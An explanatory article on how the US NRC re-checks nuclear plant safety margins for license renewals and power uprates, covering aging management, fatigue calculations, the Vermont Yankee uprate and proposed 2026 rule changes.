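# Nuclear plant license renewal and power uprates: how regulators re-check safety margins

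## Licensed years, licensed power and safety margin

A US nuclear power plant's license limits how long the plant may operate and how much heat its reactor may produce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, can change both limits. License renewal lets a plant operate past its original 40 years, so far for up to 20 more years at a time. A second renewal, which the NRC calls subsequent renewal, extends operation from 60 to 80 years. A power uprate is an approved increase in a reactor's maximum permitted heat output. The plant's original safety analysis was based on a specific operating life and power level, so an owner who wants to increase either must check which of its conclusions still hold.

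### Heat, barriers and cooling after shutdown

Reactor fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fragments fly apart and heat the pellet, and the split releases more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. In a boiling-water reactor, this water turns to steam and drives the turbine directly. In a pressurized-water reactor, the more common type in the United States, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and it heats a separate circuit that makes the steam. About a third of the heat becomes electricity, so engineers give each plant two power ratings. Megawatts thermal (MWt) measure the heat, which the license limits, and megawatts electric (MWe) measure the electrical output.

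The fragments are highly radioactive, and three barriers separate them from the public. The first is the cladding, the metal tubes that enclose the fuel and keep the fragments inside. The second is the steel reactor vessel and its piping, which hold the cooling water and anything that leaks into it. The third is the containment, a strong, nearly leak-tight building of concrete or steel that surrounds the other two.

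Operators can stop the splitting of uranium within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fragments keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is 6 or 7 percent of full power. It falls to about 1.5 percent after an hour and roughly half a percent after a day. For a 3,000 MWt reactor, that means about 200 megawatts at first and about 15 megawatts the next day, enough to boil away the water and destroy the fuel if the water isn't replaced. Much of reactor safety therefore consists of getting water to the fuel after shutdown. Decay heat rises with the reactor's power before shutdown, so a plant with a 15 percent uprate has about 15 percent more decay heat to remove.

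### Three levels of margin

To judge whether a barrier will hold, engineers calculate the worst temperature, pressure or stress that the plant would reach in a given accident. This value may not exceed the acceptance limit, which the regulator sets below the value at which the barrier would fail. Safety margin is the difference between the calculated value and the failure value, and the acceptance limit divides it into two parts.

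Cladding temperature is the standard example. If a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel heats up until the emergency pumps refill the vessel. This is a design-basis accident, which means the owner must show by analysis that the plant can withstand it. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set a limit of 2,200°F for the hottest point on the cladding in such an accident, and that limit has applied to the uprates approved since 1977. Near and above this temperature, steam reacts quickly with the zirconium in the cladding. The reaction gives off hydrogen and more heat, and it leaves the metal brittle, so the tubes may shatter when cold water reaches them.

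The temperature at which cladding fails varies, depending largely on how long it stays hot and how much it has already corroded. As an illustration, if cladding failed at 2,500°F and the owner calculated a peak of 1,900°F, the margin would be 600 degrees. Both figures are invented, but the NRC's limit of 2,200°F is real. The owner can use the 300 degrees between the calculated peak and the limit, and an owner who wants more power will often use some of them. The 300 degrees between the limit and failure cover what the tests and models may have missed, and the owner cannot use them unless the NRC changes the limit.

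The margin can shrink in three ways, shown here with a loss of 150 degrees each time.

| Case (invented values, °F) | Calculated peak | Actual peak | Failure | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant as first analyzed | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,500 | 600 |
| The load rises | 2,050 | 2,050 | 2,500 | 450 |
| The part weakens | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,350 | 450 |
| The estimate was wrong | 1,900 | 2,050 | 2,500 | 450 |
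| All of these together | 2,050 | 2,200 | 2,350 | 150 |

A rise in load is the easiest to see because the owner has to redo the calculation, and the new figure is closer to the limit. A weakened part changes neither the calculated peak nor the limit, so only someone who examines the part, or a sample of the same material, will notice. A wrong estimate involves no change in the plant. The margin was always smaller than people believed, and they find out only through a better measurement, a better model or an accident. In the last row, the owner's papers still show compliance with 150 degrees to spare, although three quarters of the original margin has gone.

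A renewal mainly gives parts more time to weaken, while an uprate mainly raises the load on them but also tends to make them weaken faster. Fidlow (2026), in *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities*, a study by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy for Idaho National Laboratory, notes that the higher temperatures, pressures and flow rates after an uprate generally speed up degradation. Owners therefore have to inspect and test the parts more often.

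### Why 40 years

Congress set the 40-year license term in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to the NRC's *Additional Information on Orientation*, the model was the Communications Act of 1934, under which radio stations held licenses for several years and could renew them as long as they kept to their charters. Congress chose 40 years because electric customers typically paid off a power plant through their rates in about that time. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Subsequent License Renewal* also cites antitrust considerations. The term was not based on any finding about how long a reactor lasts, and the NRC states outright that there was no safety argument for it.

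The 40-year license term was chosen for financial reasons, but it later became an input to safety calculations. Designers deciding how thick to make a pipe, or how much radiation a cable must tolerate, need to assume a period of service, and the license supplied one. The NRC acknowledges that some systems, structures and components may therefore have been engineered for an expected 40 years. Metal fatigue is a typical case. A plant's metal parts expand and contract each time it heats up and cools down, so designers estimated how many of these cycles 40 years would bring and checked that the metal could withstand them. Anyone who extends the license term has to find the calculations that used it.

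In 1982 the NRC started a research program on the aging of nuclear plants. The researchers concluded that owners can manage many kinds of aging and, in the NRC's summary, that plant life has no technical limit as long as inspection and maintenance are effective. On this view, a plant's life ends when it costs too much to repair or replace parts that no longer meet the criteria. The origin of the 40-year term removes one reason to think that a plant is unsafe in its forty-first year, but showing that a particular vessel, cable or concrete wall will last for 80 years requires evidence about that part.

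The law does not limit the number of renewals. An owner may apply once a plant has run for 20 years. The owner decides whether to apply, usually on economic grounds.

### Changing the time and the power at the same plant

A renewal changes the assumed operating time and an uprate changes the assumed power, but some forms of wear depend on the two multiplied together. The clearest example is the neutron dose to the vessel wall, which makes the steel more brittle. If the fuel arrangement stays the same, the dose grows in proportion to power, years, and the share of each year that the reactor spends at power. By this simple estimate, a reactor that would take 40 units of dose over 40 years at its original power would take 96 over 80 years at 120 percent power. The share of each year spent at power has also grown. Fidlow puts the US fleet's average output at about 60 percent of its maximum in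 the late 1980s and about 93 percent today, so a calendar year now adds more dose than it did then. Owners can reduce the dose by placing less-reactive fuel near the wall, and actual figures vary considerably from plant to plant.

The Edwin I. Hatch plant in Georgia has had its licenses renewed and its power raised more than once. Its two boiling-water reactors entered commercial operation in 1975 and 1979 with 40-year licenses. The NRC extended the licenses by 20 years in 2002, and in June 2026 it cleared both units to run until the mid-2050s, according to World Nuclear News' *Georgia nuclear power plant cleared for 80-year operating life* (2026). The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists three uprates for each unit: 5 percent in 1995, 8 percent in 1998 and 1.5 percent in 2003. Together they added 368 MWt to each reactor, about 15 percent of its original power. The owner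 plans to apply for another, larger uprate at both units in 2027.

Hatch is typical. All 25 reactors now licensed for 80 years also appear in the NRC's uprate table. Some increases were slight, such as the 1.64 percent gained by each of the three Oconee reactors in South Carolina, but 16 of the 25 reactors have had at least one uprate of the largest class. Most of the reactors licensed to run longest therefore also run well above their original design power.

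### The scale as of late 2026

Nearly all of the 94 commercial reactors in the United States have had their licenses renewed at least once, according to the Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026). The department counts 25 reactors, at 13 plants, with a second renewal as of June 2026. Most of the other 69 are licensed to operate for 60 years. By the end of 2023, the NRC had granted more than 90 first renewals, some of them to reactors that have since closed. Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee is one of the few operating reactors without a renewal. The NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* lists its owner as due to apply in the last quarter of 2026.

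Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses* (2026), published on November 27, gives the same total of 25 and reports that the NRC approved 16 of these second renewals in the 18 months to June. The latest were for Robinson 2 and the two St. Lucie reactors in April and the two Hatch reactors in June. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, which covers April to June 2026, lists no further renewal decisions before the end of the year. It lists applications for seven more reactors that are under review or about to be, including Brunswick 1 and 2 in North Carolina, whose owner also plans to request a small uprate early in 2027.

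The NRC has approved 172 uprates since 1977, adding 24,089 MWt, or about 8,030 MWe, roughly the output of eight large reactors. The smallest uprates, of 1 or 2 percent, come from measuring power more accurately. Increases of around 5 to 7 percent use margin already in the design, and "extended" uprates of up to 20 percent require major new equipment. The 34 extended uprates account for about half of the added heat, by Fidlow's count. Boiling-water reactors now run on average at 114 percent of their original power and pressurized-water reactors at about 105 percent. The two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania have the highest figure, at nearly 122 percent.

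The total of 8,030 MWe counts all of these approved uprates, including some at plants that have since closed, such as Vermont Yankee, so the capacity in service today is smaller. The NRC leaves out six early increases at plants that then held provisional licenses. It also leaves out one at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, which the owner gave up in 2004, before using it, because of doubts about a flow meter.

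Uprates have been rare recently. The NRC last approved one of the two larger kinds in 2017 and one of any kind in November 2021, and it completed none in the second quarter of 2026. In March 2026, the NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* forecast 32 applications from 2026 to 2032, 20 of them for extended uprates, with a combined 7,336 MWt, or about 2,422 MWe. The agency's list of units has only 30 entries, so "about 30" is the safer figure.

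Demand for electricity and federal policy are both encouraging more power uprates. In October 2026 the reactor owner Constellation signed a 20-year power contract with Google. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026) reports that the contract will support uprates at 11 reactors. Later that month the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion, which would help finance an increase of 1.1 gigawatts at eight plants, according to *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (Patel, 2026). The contract and the loan may cover some of the same reactors, so adding their capacity figures could count some uprates twice.

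A 2025 executive order told the Department of Energy to facilitate 5 gigawatts of uprates by 2030, more than twice the total in the applications that the NRC expects from owners. The department's program seeks 5 gigawatts by 2029 but counts restarts of closed reactors toward it, as ExchangeMonitor's *DOE looks to squeeze up to 5 GW* (2026) reports. Fidlow estimates that a little over 4 gigawatts would be available if every reactor reached the highest level that others of its type have achieved. Reactor vendors see room for more, up to 30 percent above original power for boiling-water reactors and about 20 percent for pressurized-water reactors. Uprates of that size would require new fuel designs, larger changes to equipment, and changes to the rules for safety analysis.

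## What an applicant must show, and what is not reopened

An owner who wants to run a plant for more years applies under the license renewal rule, Part 54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), which contains the NRC's rules. To raise the plant's power output, the owner asks the NRC to amend the existing license. Plants also make many smaller changes, and 10 CFR 50.59 determines which of these an owner may make without asking the NRC. In each case, the owner starts from the plant's current licensing basis, meaning all the requirements, commitments and analyses that its license is based on at the time.

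### The renewal rule and its revision

The NRC adopted Part 54 in December 1991 on two principles, which still hold. One is that its everyday oversight, through inspections, enforcement and new requirements, keeps each operating plant's licensing basis adequate. The only general exception the agency found was aging in the added years. The other is that the licensing basis carries over, so the owner must meet it in year 55 just as in year 35. An applicant therefore doesn't have to prove again that the plant is safe, only that aging won't stop it from meeting its existing requirements.

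The 1991 rule was hard to apply because it limited the review to "age-related degradation unique to license renewal." The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal; Revisions* (1995) explains that aging is continuous, that owners already had programs to deal with much of it, and that nobody had identified a form of aging that occurs only after year 40. The rule also emphasized the mechanisms by which parts age, and the NRC came to think that identifying them all could become an "open-ended research project." In November 1992, lawyers for Northern States Power, a Minnesota utility, sent the agency proposals for a more workable process. The NRC held a public workshop on the alternatives in September 1993.

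The May 1995 revision dropped the phrase. Applicants now have to deal with the effects of aging, such as a thinner pipe wall, whatever mechanism causes them. The NRC also shortened the list of equipment that applicants must review and added a separate requirement for calculations that assume a 40-year life.

The state of Illinois objected that owners cannot manage an effect without understanding its cause. The NRC partly agreed. It said that an owner who finds a degraded part should look for the cause, and it made an exception for well-understood mechanisms such as neutron embrittlement. The exception matters because a brittle vessel can still hold pressure in normal service. Checking that it holds pressure would not reveal the problem until an accident put it under unusual stress, so the owner has to understand the mechanism and predict how it will progress.

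### From the whole plant to the parts under review

An applicant starts with the whole plant and narrows it down in two steps, called scoping and screening. Scoping picks out the equipment and structures that matter to safety. The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Safety* lists three groups:

- Safety-related equipment, which keeps the reactor's cooling system intact, shuts the reactor down safely, or limits radioactive releases in an accident.
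- Other equipment whose failure could stop safety-related equipment from working. An example is a pipe above an emergency pump that might fall on it in an earthquake.
- Equipment that the owner needs in order to meet five specific regulations. These cover fires, electrical equipment that must work in accident conditions, sudden cooling of a pressurized vessel, failure of the control rods to insert, and loss of all alternating-current power.

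The 1991 rule also covered any equipment that had to be in working order under the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its license. The NRC removed this group because it included weather instruments and other items with little bearing on public safety.

Commenters disagreed about how far owners should trace the effects of one failure on other equipment. The Sierra Club wanted the NRC to include all non-safety equipment, since its failure could go unnoticed and cause other failures. Several commenters wanted to count only equipment whose failure would "directly" prevent a safety function. The NRC accepted neither position. Owners must follow a chain of failures if their licensing basis already includes it or experience has shown that it happens, but they may ignore purely hypothetical ones. This limit keeps the review manageable but leaves out any dependency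 that nobody has noticed.

Screening then keeps only the parts that are both passive and long-lived. A passive part does its job without moving or changing its configuration or properties. The reactor vessel, pipes, cables and containment are passive. A part is long-lived if the owner does not replace it on a fixed schedule. Some machines contain both passive and active parts. For example, the owner must review a pump's casing because it holds pressure, but the impeller turning inside it is exempt.

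The NRC exempts active parts because their decline is easier to detect. Technicians can measure a pump's flow or time a valve as it closes. About every 18 months, staff at a typical plant simulate a large pipe break combined with a loss of outside power and check that the diesel generators start, the valves close and the emergency pumps run. Passive parts are harder to test. An inspector can measure the thickness of a pipe wall, but inspection alone cannot show that the pipe would survive an earthquake. Cables were a particular concern in 1995. Heat and radiation can crack their insulation, and a weakened cable may keep working until an accident exposes it to harsher conditions. At the time, no method could determine how much life a cable in service had left.

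The exemption also relied on the maintenance rule, which requires owners to monitor how well their maintenance works. The rule would not take effect until July 1996, and two commenters objected that the NRC was relying on it too early. The NRC answered that its inspectors had found maintenance programs generally adequate and improving. But the same inspections had found common weaknesses, including poor analysis of why equipment failed, which had led to repeat failures. Those findings were part of the reason the NRC adopted the rule.

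For every part that remains after screening, the owner must show that it will manage aging well enough for the part to keep doing its job. Usually the owner describes an aging management program, a set of inspections, tests and repairs meant to find and correct wear in time. Owners can take programs from an NRC catalog, the *Generic Aging Lessons Learned* report. The NRC gives departures from the catalog a fuller technical review. New Jersey wanted owners to determine the actual condition of their equipment at the 40-year point. The NRC said that a one-time inspection might be a logical place to start but did not require one.

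### Calculations that assume 40 years

A time-limited aging analysis is a safety calculation in the licensing basis whose result depends on an assumed operating life, usually 40 years. Typical subjects are embrittlement of the vessel, metal fatigue, and the tension in the steel tendons that squeeze a concrete containment. The owner must find and list these calculations, including some that the NRC has never seen. For example, a plant's safety report may state only that a design meets an engineering code, while a fatigue calculation required by that code exists only in the owner's files.

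For each analysis, the owner must show that the existing calculation remains valid for the added years, extend the calculation to cover them, or show that it will manage the aging instead. For metal fatigue, the designers may have allowed for enough heating and cooling cycles to cover 60 years. If not, the owner can recalculate with the number of cycles expected by year 60 and check that the metal still meets its limit. Or it can count the cycles as they occur and inspect, repair or replace the part before it reaches the limit. The first two options are settled on paper when the owner applies, while the third depends on work that its staff may have to do decades later.

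One commenter pointed out that the NRC's own decisions could also depend on a 40-year life. The agency had sometimes decided not to require a modification because the benefits did not justify the cost, and a longer life would add to the benefits. When the NRC checked this for the 1991 rule, it found three issues worth re-examining among 139 safety issues that it had closed by October 1990 without ordering changes. For two of them, it reached the same decision after considering 20 more years of operation. It was already reconsidering the third, about supplies of a drug that protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, for separate reasons. The NRC concluded that the extra years seldom affect such decisions, so applicants need not revisit them. Its check covered 60 years of operation, not the 80 that a second renewal allows.

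### The standard for approval

The NRC may renew a license if the owner has identified the actions needed to address aging and time-limited analyses, and has taken them or will take them. These actions must give reasonable assurance that the plant will continue to operate in line with its licensing basis. An owner can therefore win approval partly on commitments, such as an inspection program that begins years later. Reasonable assurance is less than a guarantee. In 1995 the Department of Energy worried that the draft rule could seem to demand proof that no part would fail, and the NRC changed the wording to require that owners "adequately" manage the effects of aging. The agency also carries out an environmental review.

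The same limits apply to public hearings on a renewal. Someone who believes a plant is unsafe today cannot normally raise the matter there. They must instead ask the NRC to take action against the plant or to change its own rules.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed changes to Part 54 as part of a much larger revision of its reactor rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the 553-page proposal as possibly the most consequential of its kind in a generation. Comments closed on August 31, and the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December, according to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (American Nuclear Society, 2026).

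The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would raise the maximum renewal from 20 years to 40. It would also let owners apply at any time in their current term and use risk information to help decide which parts need an aging review. The NRC set the 20-year limit in 1991 partly so that it could reassess what it knew about aging at each renewal. It now argues that most US reactors have run for more than 40 years and that their owners have found and corrected aging problems in time.

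Under the proposal, a plant in its first renewal period could get approval to run for 100 years, and a plant in its second for 120. The NRC's current guidance on aging covers only the first 80 years, so applicants would have to consider what to add for the later years. No US power reactor has yet run for 60 years, so the experience the NRC cites is only indirect evidence about years 80 to 120.

### What an uprate application must show

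A reactor's license sets its maximum heat output, so any uprate requires a license amendment. The owner submits analyses for the new power level, NRC staff review them and publish a safety evaluation, and members of the public may request a hearing. The NRC divides uprates into three types.

| Type | Usual size | Source of the extra power |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Less than 2 percent | More accurate measurement of reactor power, so the owner can run closer to the level already analyzed |
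| Stretch | Up to about 7 percent | Margin in the existing design, often with new instrument settings but few major changes to equipment |
| Extended | Up to 20 percent | Major changes to equipment such as turbines, pumps, generators and transformers |

The three uprates at each Hatch reactor were a stretch, an extended and a measurement uprate, in that order.

Larger uprates need more analysis. Accident calculations have traditionally assumed that the reactor runs 2 percent above its licensed power, to allow for measurement error, so many of them still hold after a measurement uprate. An extended uprate goes well beyond that allowance. In December 2003, the NRC issued a review standard, RS-001, for extended uprate applications. It gives the staff a list of topics, the acceptance criteria for each and a template for the safety evaluation, with separate versions for boiling-water and pressurized-water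 reactors.

RS-001 covers 13 technical areas. Some subjects, such as the condition of the vessel and piping, also come up in a renewal. RS-001 also covers subjects that a renewal does not: the performance of the emergency cooling systems, the pressure inside the containment after a pipe break, radiation doses to the public in an accident, the time operators have to respond, and the plan for raising power in stages. An owner seeking an extended uprate must therefore redo much more of the plant's accident analysis than an owner seeking a renewal.

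An uprate review doesn't require an old plant to meet the standards for a new one. Much of RS-001 relies on the NRC's general design criteria, but some plants were licensed before those criteria existed. Reviewers judge these plants by the equivalent requirements in each plant's licensing basis.

### Changes an owner may make alone

Owners regularly replace equipment, revise procedures and run tests. Under 10 CFR 50.59 they may do so without prior approval, unless the change would alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. An owner needs approval for a change that would:

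1. more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report covers;
2. more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident;
4. more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make a new type of accident possible;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from those already analyzed;
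7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers around the fuel's radioactive material; or
8. depart from a method of analysis described in the safety report.

The owner makes this judgment itself, keeps a record and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. A mistake may therefore go unnoticed until an inspection or an equipment failure. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California relied largely on this rule to install new steam generators, one of which leaked within a year of starting up.

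The July 2026 proposal would change how owners apply three of the criteria. For the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions, an owner could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure rates of equipment and people to estimate how often accidents such as core damage would occur. If the frequencies of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material rose by a small enough amount in the model, the owner could treat the increase as minimal. The model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would need to have accepted it in an earlier application. The owner would also have to preserve safety margins and independent layers of protection.

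The NRC did not allow this in 1999, when it wrote the present criteria, but it left the possibility open. It now considers the models mature enough. The results could differ considerably from judging a single piece of equipment. Suppose failures of one pump contribute 1 percent of a plant's estimated core damage frequency. A change that doubled the pump's failure rate would raise the total by only about 1 percent. Supporters would say that this directs attention to the changes that matter most. However, the conclusion depends on the model, which may leave out ways the pump affects other equipment.

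The proposed change to the rules on methods of analysis affects safety margin more directly. At present an owner may alter a method without approval only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another method only if the NRC has already approved it for that purpose. The agency chose these terms in 1999 to keep control of the margins built into the older methods. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve an owner's program for checking a given kind of model, and the owner could then change the model without further approval if it passed the checks. The owner would have to confirm that the software solves its equations correctly, compare its predictions with measurements, and estimate how large the errors might be.

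The NRC argues that computing has advanced so far that the present rule discourages owners from adopting more accurate tools. That is a reasonable concern, but a new method can also create usable margin without any change in the plant. Suppose an old method puts peak cladding temperature at 2,100°F and a new one puts it at 1,950°F, against the limit of 2,200°F. The owner's available margin grows from 100 to 250 degrees, and the owner could use the difference to support an uprate. The old method may have been more cautious than necessary, but if the new one is wrong, using the extra 150 degrees will reduce the plant's actual margin while the calculations still show compliance.

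A new method can also hide the effect of a physical change. If a modification raises the peak temperature by 100 degrees but the new method lowers the estimate by 150, the plant appears safer. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that an owner must use the same valid method to analyze the plant before and after a change.

### Emergency planning, new hazards and compliance

License renewal leaves out some matters that may concern a plant's neighbors more than aging pipes do. An applicant does not have to show that its evacuation plans suit a population that has grown since the plant opened, or that the plant could withstand a more severe earthquake or flood than its designers assumed, even if scientists now expect one. The NRC also doesn't require verification that the plant complies with its whole licensing basis as a condition of renewal. Critics argue that a decision to allow 20 more years of operation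 is an obvious time to examine all of this.

The NRC replies that such matters are not specific to the added years. If an evacuation plan is inadequate, the agency should deal with it now rather than wait for a renewal application that may never come. When Illinois asked it to include the equipment used to decide how to protect the public during an accident, the NRC answered that it had examined emergency planning for the 1991 rule and that its conclusions still held. It treats new information about hazards the same way. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, it told all operating US plants to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards, regardless of when their licenses were due to expire.

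The NRC's position depends on its everyday oversight finding and correcting these problems. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in the 1990s that the agency should check both the documents and the plant before renewing a license. The NRC answered that its inspectors check samples, that it expects some violations, and that its oversight had found every problem the critics cited. Those cases are evidence that oversight finds problems, but they don't indicate how many it misses, because critics could cite only problems that someone had found.

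Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, one of the first plants to prepare for renewal, is a difficult case for the NRC. The preparation prompted a closer look at whether the reactor vessel had become too brittle to be safe under the plant's original license. The owner closed the plant in 1992 without showing that the vessel met its existing requirements. The NRC called the closure an economic decision and did not accept that the case showed a weakness in its oversight. One commenter warned that other owners might lose the remaining years of their current licenses by examining their plants for an extension.

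For oversight to correct an outdated licensing basis, the NRC must also be able to impose new requirements on existing plants. Under its backfit rule, the agency must generally show that a new requirement would substantially improve safety and justify its cost, unless the plant needs it for adequate protection of the public. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed to revise how it sets new requirements for existing plants. A stricter test would weaken the agency's case for leaving emergency planning and new hazards out of renewal, because the agency would have less power to deal with them at other times. Many other countries reconsider such matters in a broad review of each plant every ten years.

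## Redoing the calculations for more years and more power

A new calculation is the cheapest evidence an owner can offer for more years or more power, because it doesn't require shutting the plant down, cutting out a sample or buying equipment. Much of a renewal or uprate application consists of existing analyses that engineers have rerun with a longer life or a higher power. If a result exceeds its acceptance limit, the owner can often revise the calculation instead of changing the plant.

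### Metal fatigue after 60 and 80 years

Repeated stretching can crack metal at a stress it would easily withstand once. In a reactor, much of the stretching comes from temperature changes. When hot water enters a cool pipe, the inner surface expands while the colder metal behind it restrains it, and the stress reverses when the pipe cools.

Engineers track this wear with a figure called cumulative usage. For each kind of cycle, they divide the number of cycles they expect (n) by the number that the design code allows at that level of stress (N). Then they add up the fractions:

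usage = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + ...

Each kind of stress cycle uses up a fraction of a part's fatigue life, and the fractions may not add up to more than 1. Suppose the code allows a pipe nozzle 1,000 full heatups and cooldowns, or 10,000 smaller swings caused by changes in power. If the designers expected 200 full cycles and 2,000 smaller swings in 40 years, each kind uses up 0.2 of the nozzle's fatigue life, and the total is 0.4. At the same rate, the total would reach 0.6 after 60 years and 0.8 after 80, still within the limit.

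| Years (invented values) | Heatups and cooldowns | Power changes | Usage in air | Usage in reactor water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 300 | 3,000 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 400 | 4,000 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The last column corrects for the shortening of fatigue life by hot reactor water, which the original designers usually left out. The code, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, relies on fatigue tests in air, but the inside of a reactor pipe is in contact with hot water. The NRC's *NUREG/CR-6909, Revision 1* (2018) reviews laboratory data on metal in reactor water and reports that, under unfavorable conditions, fatigue life is about 3 times shorter than in air for nickel-chromium-iron alloys, 12 times shorter for common stainless steels and 17 times shorter for carbon and low-alloy steels. The size of the effect depends on the alloy, the temperature,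 the oxygen in the water and how slowly the metal stretches.

To correct for the water, an engineer multiplies the usage by the ratio of fatigue life in air to fatigue life in water. With a ratio of 2.5, the nozzle reaches the limit at year 40 and twice the limit by year 80.

A part can reach a usage of 1 without being about to crack, because the code's curves include a margin of 2 on stress and 20 on the number of cycles. In the first edition of its review, the NRC examined whether these margins are larger than necessary. Part of the margin is needed to cover the scatter in test results and the differences between a small polished specimen and a large, rougher component. The correction for water may be too severe in some cases, since the effect was smaller than the formula predicts in some tests that reproduced a realistic series of hot and cold shocks.

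### Bringing fatigue usage below the limit

If an owner's figure comes out above 1, the first of several remedies is to count the cycles that have actually occurred. Designers tended to assume more shutdowns than plants have had. If the nozzle had gone through only 80 heatups and 800 power changes by year 40, and the same rate continued, its usage at year 80 would be 0.32 in air and 0.8 in water. The owner has to keep counting because the result depends on that rate holding for the next 40 years.

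Another remedy is a more detailed stress model. Early analysts saved effort by treating many mild temperature swings as if each were the worst one. A computer model can calculate the stress from each swing separately, and a modest drop in calculated stress can greatly increase the allowed number of cycles. If the allowed numbers doubled, the nozzle's usage at year 80 would fall from 2.0 to 1.0. Engineers can also calculate the water's effect from the actual temperature and rate of stretching in each cycle rather than from the worst combination.

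Both remedies replace a cautious estimate of wear with a closer one, without making the metal any stronger. This is legitimate as long as the new figures are right. If the usage is still too high, the owner can inspect the part for cracks, often enough that a crack too small to detect in one inspection could not grow to a dangerous size before the next. The owner can also replace the part, which resets the usage to zero.

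### Twenty percent more heat at Vermont Yankee

A power uprate affects many more calculations. Vermont Yankee, a boiling-water reactor, is a well-documented example. In September 2003 its owner, Entergy, applied to raise the reactor's power by 20 percent, from 1,593 to 1,912 MWt. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside experts that advises the NRC, reviewed the case in a letter to the agency's chairman, *Vermont Yankee Extended Power Uprate* (2006). The NRC approved the uprate two months later.

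Decay heat rises by the same 20 percent, from about 24 to 29 megawatts an hour after shutdown.

The cladding temperature after a pipe break need not rise nearly as much, because it depends mainly on the hottest fuel in the core. Fuel in some positions normally produces much more heat than the average. At Vermont Yankee, most of the extra power came from evening out these differences by raising the output of the cooler fuel. If the average fuel assembly produces 100 units of heat and the hottest produces 150, raising the average to 120 while holding the hottest at 150 gives 20 percent more power with little change in the worst cladding temperature. But more of the fuel then runs close to the hottest level, so more tubes would be at risk if the calculation were wrong.

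Just after a pipe breaks, pressure in the containment surges as hot water from the reactor flashes into steam. The uprate has a limited effect on this surge because it left the reactor's operating pressure essentially unchanged. Over the following hours, decay heat has more influence on the pressure. At a boiling-water reactor of this type, the steam condenses in the suppression pool, a large ring-shaped tank of water. Emergency pumps send water from the pool to the reactor, and it flows out of the break and back to the pool, carrying heat with it. Before the uprate, the pool's calculated peak temperature was below 185°F (NRC, 1998). With 20 percent more decay heat and the same heat exchangers, the pool gets hotter.

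Operators also have less time to respond at higher power. If decay heat would boil away a given amount of water in 60 minutes, 20 percent more heat would do it in 50. Entergy calculated the time available for each critical action at the new power, reprogrammed its control-room simulator to match, and had its operators practice on it. The ACRS accepted the results as showing that the operators could still respond in time.

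| Vermont Yankee | At 1,593 MWt | At 1,912 MWt |
|---|---|---|
| Decay heat after one hour (approximate) | 24 MW | 29 MW |
| Decay heat after one day (approximate) | 8 MW | 9.6 MW |
| Feedwater pumps needed at full power | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Containment pressure that emergency pumps rely on after a large pipe break | None | Up to 6 psi, with some needed for 56 hours |
| The same, if the control rods fail to insert | None | Up to 2 psi, for 1 hour |

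Vermont Yankee's power increase left it without a spare feedwater pump, a loss of margin that temperatures and pressures would not show. These pumps supply the reactor with water in normal operation. The plant needed all three at the new power, so the failure of one would automatically reduce the reactor's output. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (Ennis, 2006), the letter issuing the license amendment, the NRC required Entergy to confirm by testing that losing one of the pumps upstream would not shut off all the feedwater.

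### Best estimates with stated uncertainty

Under the NRC's rules of the 1970s, owners had to analyze emergency cooling with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as 20 percent more decay heat than the standard of the time predicted and a reactor power 2 percent above the licensed level. Since 1988 they may instead use a best-estimate model, which is meant to give the most realistic value and usually leaves more room under the same limit. They must then calculate how uncertain that value is and show that, even with this uncertainty, the plant would very probably stay below the limit.

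The usual test is 95 percent probability with 95 percent confidence. Analysts give each uncertain input a range, such as the amount of decay heat or how fast heat passes from the cladding to the water. A computer picks a random value from each range, simulates the accident and records the peak cladding temperature, then repeats this with new values, often for a total of 59 runs. If 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below a certain temperature, the chance that 59 random runs all stay below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. Analysts can therefore be 95 percent confident that the highest of the 59 results is at or above that temperature, and they compare this result with the limit of 2,200°F.

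The older approach usually gives a higher answer because it assumes that the worst conditions all occur at once. NRC's *The Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Reactor Safety Analysis* lists more than 20 pessimistic assumptions in typical calculations of suppression pool temperature. The pool starts at its highest permitted temperature and lowest permitted level, the heat exchangers are as dirty as allowed, the river or sea water cooling them is at its warmest, and the most damaging equipment failure occurs. If five such conditions were independent and each held a tenth of the time, all five would coincide only one time in 100,000.

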